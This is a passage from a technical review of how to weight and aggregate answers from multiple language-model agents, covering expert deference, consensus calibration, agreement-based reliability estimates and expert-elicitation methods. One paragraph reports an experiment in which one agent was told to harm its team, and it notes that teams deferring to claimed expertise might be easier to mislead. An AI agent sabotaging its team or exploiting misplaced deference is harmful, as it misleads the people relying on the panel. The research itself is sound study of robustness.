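| None (random choice) | 46.2 | 0% |
| The task and descriptions of the interfaces | 52.4 | 35% |
| Also capability cards and measured performance | 58.3 | 69% |
| Also records of similar past tasks | 61.0 | 85% |
| Ideal choice, made with hindsight | 63.6 | 100% |

Tang and colleagues added capability definitions, harness cards, and summaries of measured performance and cost all at once. Any of these could account for the rise from 52.4 to 58.3, so the result doesn't show how much the cards helped. The cards were also annotations within the researchers' own system, not advertisements from competing providers. Although the benchmarks were new, the router's memory grew during the test, so for later tasks the router could consult verified results from earlier ones.

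None of these studies directly compares the cards with measured results by routing the same tasks once with each alone. The closest evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who found that an outside model given another model's record predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from a description of the situation. This favours records, but it concerns predicting behaviour, not choosing an agent.

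### Teams that know who the expert is

Even if a panel finds out which member is best, its members still have to act on that information. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do. In most of the experiments, four agents first answered alone, then shared their answers and talked for four rounds. Each then gave a final answer, and the team's answer was the majority vote.

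Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In two, the team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's position and its correct position, so an item in third place that belongs in first adds 2. A random order would have an error of about 75 on the survival tasks and 5 on the election.

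The researchers created an expert by giving one agent the information behind the correct ranking. In one condition, they told the whole team who the expert was and instructed the agents to adopt the expert's complete ranking, changing it only for a specific reason. In another, all four agents had that information.

| Average error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
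|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Telling teams which agent was the expert helped in the election task but hardly at all in the survival tasks. Teams did worse than their expert when the other three agents knew less. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion alone did not cause the loss. Pappu and colleagues contrast this with studies of people, in which teams usually match their best member once they know who it is.

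#### Compromise with the expert

In one transcript, the team discussed where to rank a portable heater for use on the moon. The expert refused to move it up, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such moves in the transcripts, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. In the moon and election tasks, teams whose non-experts compromised more fell further behind the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams whose non-experts deferred more did better. The pattern in the sea task was similar but not statistically significant. These are correlations. The researchers suggest that training models to be agreeable causes the compromising, but this is untested.

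The gap also grew as teams went from two to four to eight members. Some of this growth is to be expected, because a single expert has half the votes in a team of two and an eighth of them in a team of eight.

Compromise can lose much of an expert's knowledge, but it also limits the damage when one member is wrong or hostile. If an expert correctly puts a probability at 90% and three others say 50%, the plain average is only 60%. If three agents correctly say 80% and a saboteur says 0%, the average is also 60%, which is much better than following the saboteur. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to harm the team, the survival rankings got only slightly worse. However, they ran each condition just three times. They also did not present the saboteur as an expert, and a team that had learned to defer to claimed expertise might be easier to mislead.

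The prompt also matters. An automated search for better instructions produced a prompt that told the agents copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. In the moon task, it cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. This closed two thirds of the gap between the team and the expert, but mainly by discouraging discussion.

#### Results on standard benchmarks

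Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Their detailed results show that teams that did not know which member was best fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a perfect choice of model on every question. The paper describes these figures as shortfalls from the best single member, even in teams that knew which member that was, but the detailed results do not support that description.

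| Accuracy (%) | Majority vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

When told which model was the expert, the teams fell about 4% to 24% short of a perfect choice and beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Even when they weren't told, discussion beat a simple majority vote every time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, discussion doubled the accuracy, which suggests that the weaker models gave extra weight to GPT-5. But discussion only came close to how well the best model did alone, except on MATH-500, where the team did much worse.

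For each question, the researchers used the answer key to name an expert that had answered correctly, if any model had. No self-report could be that accurate. Yet on Humanity's Last Exam, the teams missed at least about a quarter of the questions that the named expert had answered correctly. An accurate self-report would therefore lose some of its value if the other agents had to decide how much to trust it.

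Pappu and colleagues also let agents sit out a round if they thought they had nothing to add, which is a simple form of self-weighting. When no expert was named, average accuracy across the five benchmarks rose from 60.8% to 62.8%. A standard debate format without this option reached 62.2%, so these results give little evidence that the agents knew when to stay silent.

One version of the election task resembles a panel with accurate agent cards. Each agent had private information about one candidate, and the researchers told the team which agent knew about which candidate. The error fell from 5.0 to 3.8, while a single agent with all the information had an error of 2.6. In the survival tasks, the same kind of guide to who knew what reduced the error by less than 5%.

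### Agreement after a discussion

An aggregator may take agreement at the end of a discussion as evidence, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, show that the strength of that evidence depends on how the agents reached agreement. When agents answer independently, their wrong answers often differ, so an answer with 40% of the votes may be right far more than 40% of the time. When agents answer in a chain, an early mistake can spread to later agents. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of agents behind the winning answer overstated its accuracy.

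*One Axis, No Brake* (Yibo Hu, 2026) studies why agents fail to resist such mistakes. A model answers a multiple-choice question, reads how many of its peers chose a different option, and answers again. It sees only this count and, in some runs, the peers' average confidence, not their arguments. Changing the answer does harm exactly when the first answer was right. To accept good corrections and reject bad ones, the model therefore has to know whether it was right at first.

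Signals such as a model's stated confidence and word probabilities are an imperfect guide to whether its first answer was right. Across eight combinations of model and test, the best signal had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89. Hu collected one model's written reasons for 452 changes of answer and trained a classifier to recognise the harmful changes from the wording. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. The classifier relied on word frequencies, so a language model might get more from the same text.

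In groups of 6 to 24 agents, the outcome depended mainly on whether most agents started with the right answer. On TruthfulQA, groups reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time when most agents began right and 0% to 32% of the time when most began wrong. Adding agents did not help. Groups that mixed different models scored 60% to 66%, while their best members scored 71% to 77%. The majority usually outvoted a minority that started with the right answer, although Hu had only about 5 to 21 such cases.

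Showing the agents their peers' confidence did not change how often groups settled on a wrong answer. This is limited evidence against using stated confidence as an informal weight in discussion. If the groups saw only average confidence, as in the single-model test, an agent could not tell which of its peers was unusually sure. The experiments also used mostly small models from the same family. Hu cites other work in which debate helped, when the agents began with varied answers and exchanged well-calibrated confidence.

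Another model can read the panel's answers and estimate whether the result is right. Huang and colleagues tested three versions of this on five benchmarks, with agents that answered independently or communicated in one of four ways. On average, the models' estimates had an ECE of 0.23 to 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72. Using the share of agents that supported the winning answer as the estimate did slightly better on both, at 0.18 and 0.73. Telling the model how the agents had communicated made almost no difference.

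The averages don't show how much the results varied by subject. On TruthfulQA, the models separated right answers from wrong ones better than the vote share did (an AUROC of about 0.78 compared with 0.71), but their estimates were poorly calibrated, with an ECE above 0.5. On school mathematics problems, they separated right from wrong less well than the vote share did. A model that reads the answers may therefore add information on some subjects, but an aggregator would need past results to identify those subjects and correct the model's estimates.

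Discussion helps more when the agents start with different information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave forecasting agents some shared evidence and some that only one agent could see. Their system had Brier scores 13% and 18% better than the strongest alternative on two sets of questions. When all the agents saw the same evidence, most of the benefit of discussion disappeared. A developer can give agents different evidence without asking them how good they are. In the payment-software panel, for instance, A could receive the database records and B the reports of past attacks.

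## Weights taken from answers and track records instead

An aggregator can weight agents without self-reports by counting every agent equally, estimating reliability from how often the agents agree, or using their records on questions with known answers. Self-reports are worth collecting only if they improve on these methods.

### Reliability without an answer key

Independent agents that are usually right often give the same answer, while an agent that guesses agrees with the others only by chance. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to estimate agents' reliability from unlabelled answers, adapting a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method's "one-coin" form gives each agent a single reliability π, its chance of being right on any question, and assumes that an agent that is wrong picks one of the m other candidate answers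 at random.

The method starts with a guess for each agent's π, then alternates between two steps. First, it computes the probability that each candidate answer to each question is right. This probability is proportional to a product with one factor per agent, which is the agent's π if it chose that candidate and (1 − π)/m if it did not. Second, the method resets each agent's π to the average probability of the answers that agent gave.

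Suppose the three agents in the payment-software panel have answered 100 yes-or-no questions, and the company doesn't know the right answers. It starts by assuming that each agent is right 70% of the time.

| Pattern of answers | Questions | Chance that the more common answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 | 0.927 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 18 | 0.70 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 24 | 0.70 |
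| C disagrees with A and B | 24 | 0.70 |

The 0.70 comes from comparing two right agents and one wrong one (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147) with the reverse (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063). A sided with all the others on 34 questions, stood alone on 18 and was in a majority of two on 48, so its new reliability is

(34 × 0.927 + 18 × 0.30 + 48 × 0.70) ÷ 100 = 0.705.

The same calculation gives 0.681 for B and C. A second round gives 0.712 for A and 0.670 for B and C. The gap widens slowly until the estimates settle at 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B and C. Agents with those accuracies would produce these counts on average, so the company has the correct log-odds weights without an answer key.

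With two options, a shortcut gives the same result. For independent agents i and j,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

A agrees with B on 58 questions and with C on 58, while B and C agree on 52. The left side is therefore 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. For A, (2p − 1)² is 0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04 = 0.64, so p is 0.9.

The shortcut also exposes the method's weaknesses. If B and C had agreed on 54 questions instead of 52, the estimate for A would fall to 0.78. If C were a copy of B, they would agree on all 100, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100% and A's at only 58%. On two-option questions, agents that are usually wrong produce the same agreement as agents that are usually right, so the company has to assume that most of its agents beat chance. Rozza and colleagues prove that, under the model's assumptions, questions with three or more options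 remove this ambiguity if the accuracy of at least three agents differs from chance.

### Nine small models

Rozza and colleagues tested the method on nine models of up to 3 billion parameters and 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. They sampled eight responses from each model to each question, so that a model could split its vote between different answers.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
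| Majority vote, one answer per model | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, eight samples per model | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Weights from measured accuracy, eight samples | 76.2% |
| Weights from agreement, eight samples | 76.9% |

Weights from agreement beat the best single model by 2.0 points (interval 0.5 to 3.6). When the best model also got eight attempts at each mathematics problem, the gain shrank to 1.6 points (0.0 to 3.1). Using an answer key to set the weights gave no detectable advantage. But with only one answer per model, weights from agreement reached just 72.3%, so a developer who knew which model was best would have done better using it alone.

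Most of the gain came from 120 school mathematics problems, where the panel beat the best overall model by 20 points. That model was weak at mathematics, and other models could make up for the weakness. On the two sources that supplied three quarters of the questions, the panel and the best overall model were about equal.

When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, whether or not they shared a lineage. Rozza and colleagues added a term for shared errors, but it slightly lowered accuracy.

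The method can fail badly on small panels. When the researchers counted a model's eight samples as one piece of evidence instead of eight, the method treated every model as usually wrong and gave them all negative weights in 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels. Accuracy in those panels averaged 15.8%. Counting all eight samples separately avoided this failure in every panel tested. A developer can detect the failure without an answer key, because the chosen answer rarely matches the most common one.

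The method's probabilities are also far too high. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.991, but only 76.9% of them were right. A developer who wants usable probabilities as well as answers still needs some labelled questions to correct the probabilities.

### Predicting one agent from another

Ai and colleagues proved that log-odds weights are optimal when the agents' accuracies are known. They also developed a rule for when accuracies are unknown, which uses each agent's expected answer given another agent's answer. The aggregator calculates these expectations from past answers, so no agent has to state them.

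The idea comes from research on human crowds, where the "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Ai and colleagues reverse this rule by predicting each agent's vote from the answers that the other agents did not give, then choosing the answer whose votes most exceed the prediction.

In their example, two agents are always right and two guess on a yes-or-no question. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The reversed rule then predicts a reliable agent's chance of giving the right answer by averaging 0 (from the opposite of the other reliable agent's answer) with 0.5 for each guesser, which gives one third. For each guesser, it predicts 0.5. The right answer gets 2 votes, more than the predicted 1.67, so it wins. The reversed rule is always right in this example, while a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the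 time and the original rule 75%.

Ai and colleagues prove that, for independent agents that do no worse than guessing, the reversed rule gives the right answer an expected lead over its benchmark at least as large as majority voting does. This does not guarantee higher accuracy for every panel, and the benefit shrinks as the number of options grows.

They also estimated each model's accuracy from patterns of agreement and used the estimates to set log-odds weights. With four fairly strong models on MMLU, majority voting scored 89.3%, the reversed rule 90.0% and the estimated weights 90.4%. The best single model scored 91.0%, but identifying it requires an answer key. When Rozza and colleagues tried this method on their own panel, the estimates overstated accuracy by 0.10 to 0.14 on average but ranked the models almost perfectly, and the ranking matters more for weighting.

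Answers can be weighted by how much they agree, even when they all come from one model. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, sampled a small model 128 times per question and divided the samples into 16 groups. Groups whose members agreed kept most of their weight, while much of the other groups' weight went to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. The model's own estimate of whether it was right had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, though the unusually random sampling may have made that estimate worse.

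### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of two Claude Opus 4.6 runs and one run each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 improved the forecasting agents' Brier score from 0.130 to 0.125. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* reports that the two Opus runs scored the same overall but followed different leads. For example, both forecast whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed environmental bill, which it later did. One run searched for the bill's procedural history and gave it a 30% chance, while the other found that Brazil was about to host a climate summit and gave it 35%.

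An exact identity explains the improvement:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

The four runs averaged 0.138, so the last term is about 0.013, a typical distance of 11 or 12 percentage points. Averaging improves accuracy when the runs disagree, even if we don't know which run is better. Each extra Opus run costs about $0.55 per question.

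Better weights could improve the result further, but only if the aggregator estimates them well. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.5. Giving the better one a weight w produces an error variance of

w² + 1.5(1 − w)².

Suppose two forecasters make uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the more accurate forecaster is 0.6, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.60, compared with 0.625 for equal weights. Knowing both forecasters' variances exactly reduces the combined variance by only 4%. If the estimated weight is off by 0.2, the variance rises to 0.70, which is worse than with equal weights. If the errors are normally distributed, the aggregator needs roughly two dozen past forecasts from each forecaster to do as well as equal weights. If the variances are 1 and 1.1, it needs more than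 400 from each.

### Test questions for human experts

Researchers who combine human judgments have studied this trade-off for decades. In the method that Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s and 1990s, experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers or will learn them later, but the experts don't know them. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) describe the scoring in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that mark out a range of uncertainty. One score measures whether the true values fall inside and outside these ranges as often as they should, and another measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but accuracy dominates, so narrow ranges can't make up for being wrong. Experts who score below a threshold get no weight (*Aggregating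 predictions from experts*, 2019).

These weights can be very unequal. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions before estimating patients' risk of death. Two surgical trainees together got 93% of the weight. A scheme based on seniority would be very unlikely to give them that much.

#### Comparison with equal weights

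Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens compared. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that they judged the results by the same formula that set the weights, which may have favoured performance weights. Aspinall and colleagues cite a similar success rate of 97% in 33 later studies. In their own World Health Organization project on the sources of foodborne disease, performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of 112 panels. They attribute the lower figure to compromises such as questioning the experts remotely. All these comparisons used the same test questions to set the weights and to score them, although Aspinall and colleagues report that performance weights have also outperformed equal weights on separate questions.

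Other evidence is less favourable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. It also cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments, far more than the 10 to 20 test questions in a typical study.

A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests how to use such noisy scores. It scored eight simulated experts on 20 test questions, then tested the resulting weights on new questions. Weights proportional to the scores reduced the error measure by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Adding the cut-off that performed best on the test questions put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and removed most of the gain.

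#### Comparison with self-ratings

In the foodborne-disease study, experts who expressed more confidence by giving narrower ranges tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.40 across 72 experts). This pattern came mainly from the least accurate experts and was weaker among the better ones. Aspinall and colleagues conclude that weighting experts by self-assessed confidence tends to produce inaccurate combined judgments. A study of sea-level rise asked experts to rate their own expertise, but its organisers used test questions instead of those ratings, according to *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*.

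### Test questions for language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea to models that state a probability for every option. They scored each model on test questions by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. They then raised e to that average to get the model's weight, and scaled the weights to add up to 1.

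Two models that are each right on 80% of two-option questions can get different weights. If one always states 0.8 for its answer, its average log score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and its weight is 0.61. If the other always states 0.99, its average is −0.93 and its weight is 0.39. This kind of record gives more weight to a model that states its confidence accurately, which a record of right and wrong answers cannot do.

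| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Three frontier models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Equal average of stated probabilities | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Average weighted by test scores | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Weighting helped most in the mixed panel, where it limited the damage from weaker members but only matched the best single model. On the easier MMLU, it beat that model by 0.8 points. With five test questions per subject, separate weights for each subject gave 85.9% accuracy, compared with 86.5% from one overall weight per model. With 50, the separate weights did better, at 87.4% compared with 86.8%.

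Zheng and Zhang also report that their weights beat weights based on accuracy alone by 2.5 points in the mixed panel. This is weak evidence for using stated probabilities, because they seem to have put accuracy through the same exponential formula, which gives a model that is always right only 2.7 times the weight of one that is always wrong. Log-odds weights would have been a fairer comparison.

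### Abstention as a weight of zero

In Karge's jury theorem, agents use feedback to decide whether to vote. An agent that begins with no opinion of its reliability and gets three answers right and two wrong calculates a 66% probability that it is better than chance. It votes if the threshold for voting is 50% and abstains if the threshold is 75%.

Karge simulated groups in which half the agents were right 75% of the time and half were right 35% of the time. After 19 rounds of feedback, with a threshold of 50%, about 99% of the better agents and 9% of the worse ones vote. The voters' average accuracy is therefore about 72%, compared with 55% for the whole group. Very strict thresholds did harm because they kept good agents from qualifying.

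Under the theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided the agents are independent, their average accuracy stays above one half by a fixed margin, and competent agents always keep some minimum chance of voting. Karge has not yet tested it on language models.

The only self-knowledge an agent needs to abstain in this way is a count of its past successes. An aggregator with the same count could set the weights itself, and could also use evidence that abstention discards. On a two-option question, for example, it could give a negative weight to an agent that is right 35% of the time.

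### Adding a self-report to a track record

Elahi and colleagues combined self-reports with past results in pairs of debating models. They first recalibrated each model's stated confidence on questions with known answers. They replaced a model's original answer with its post-debate answer only if the model's confidence had risen by more than a learned threshold. They then combined the confidences for the two resulting answers as log-odds and applied their discount for shared evidence.

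The median discount was 0.65, which lowers the combined confidence of two models that agree at 0.8 each from 0.94 to 0.86. With stated confidence as the input, the combined confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the best single model's confidence did on all five benchmarks. The answers themselves improved less, with F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, ranging from 0.9 points below that model's to 3.4 points above. Elahi and colleagues did not compare their method with fixed weights based on accuracy alone, so the results don't show how much the self-reports added to the models' records.

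Bayes' rule gives the amount that a self-report should add. If an agent is right with probability p on this kind of question and makes report r, its weight on a two-option question is

ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(P(r if right)/P(r if wrong)).

The first term comes from the agent's track record. The second is positive if the agent makes that report more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and zero if it makes the report equally often either way. In the ten answers from the earlier calibration example, the agent was right six times, so the first term is 0.41. It stated a confidence of 0.9 on four of its six right answers and one of its four wrong ones, so the second term is ln(0.667/0.25) = 0.98. The total is 1.39, the weight for an accuracy of 0.8. When the agent stated 0.6, the second term is −0.81 and the weight falls to −0.41.

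A self-report adds information only if it differs between questions that the track record treats as alike, and those differences are related to whether the agent is right. A fixed list of strengths on an agent card cannot meet these conditions once the aggregator has a record for each kind of task, but an agent's confidence after checking its work might. The aggregator still needs known answers to estimate how confidence relates to accuracy, and splitting a short record by confidence level makes the estimates noisier.

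The size of the second term also matters. In the payment-software panel, A, B and C have true accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Suppose A's report is uninformative and B's and C's are equally informative. B and C should then outvote A only if each gives a report that is more than twice as common after its right answers as after its wrong ones.
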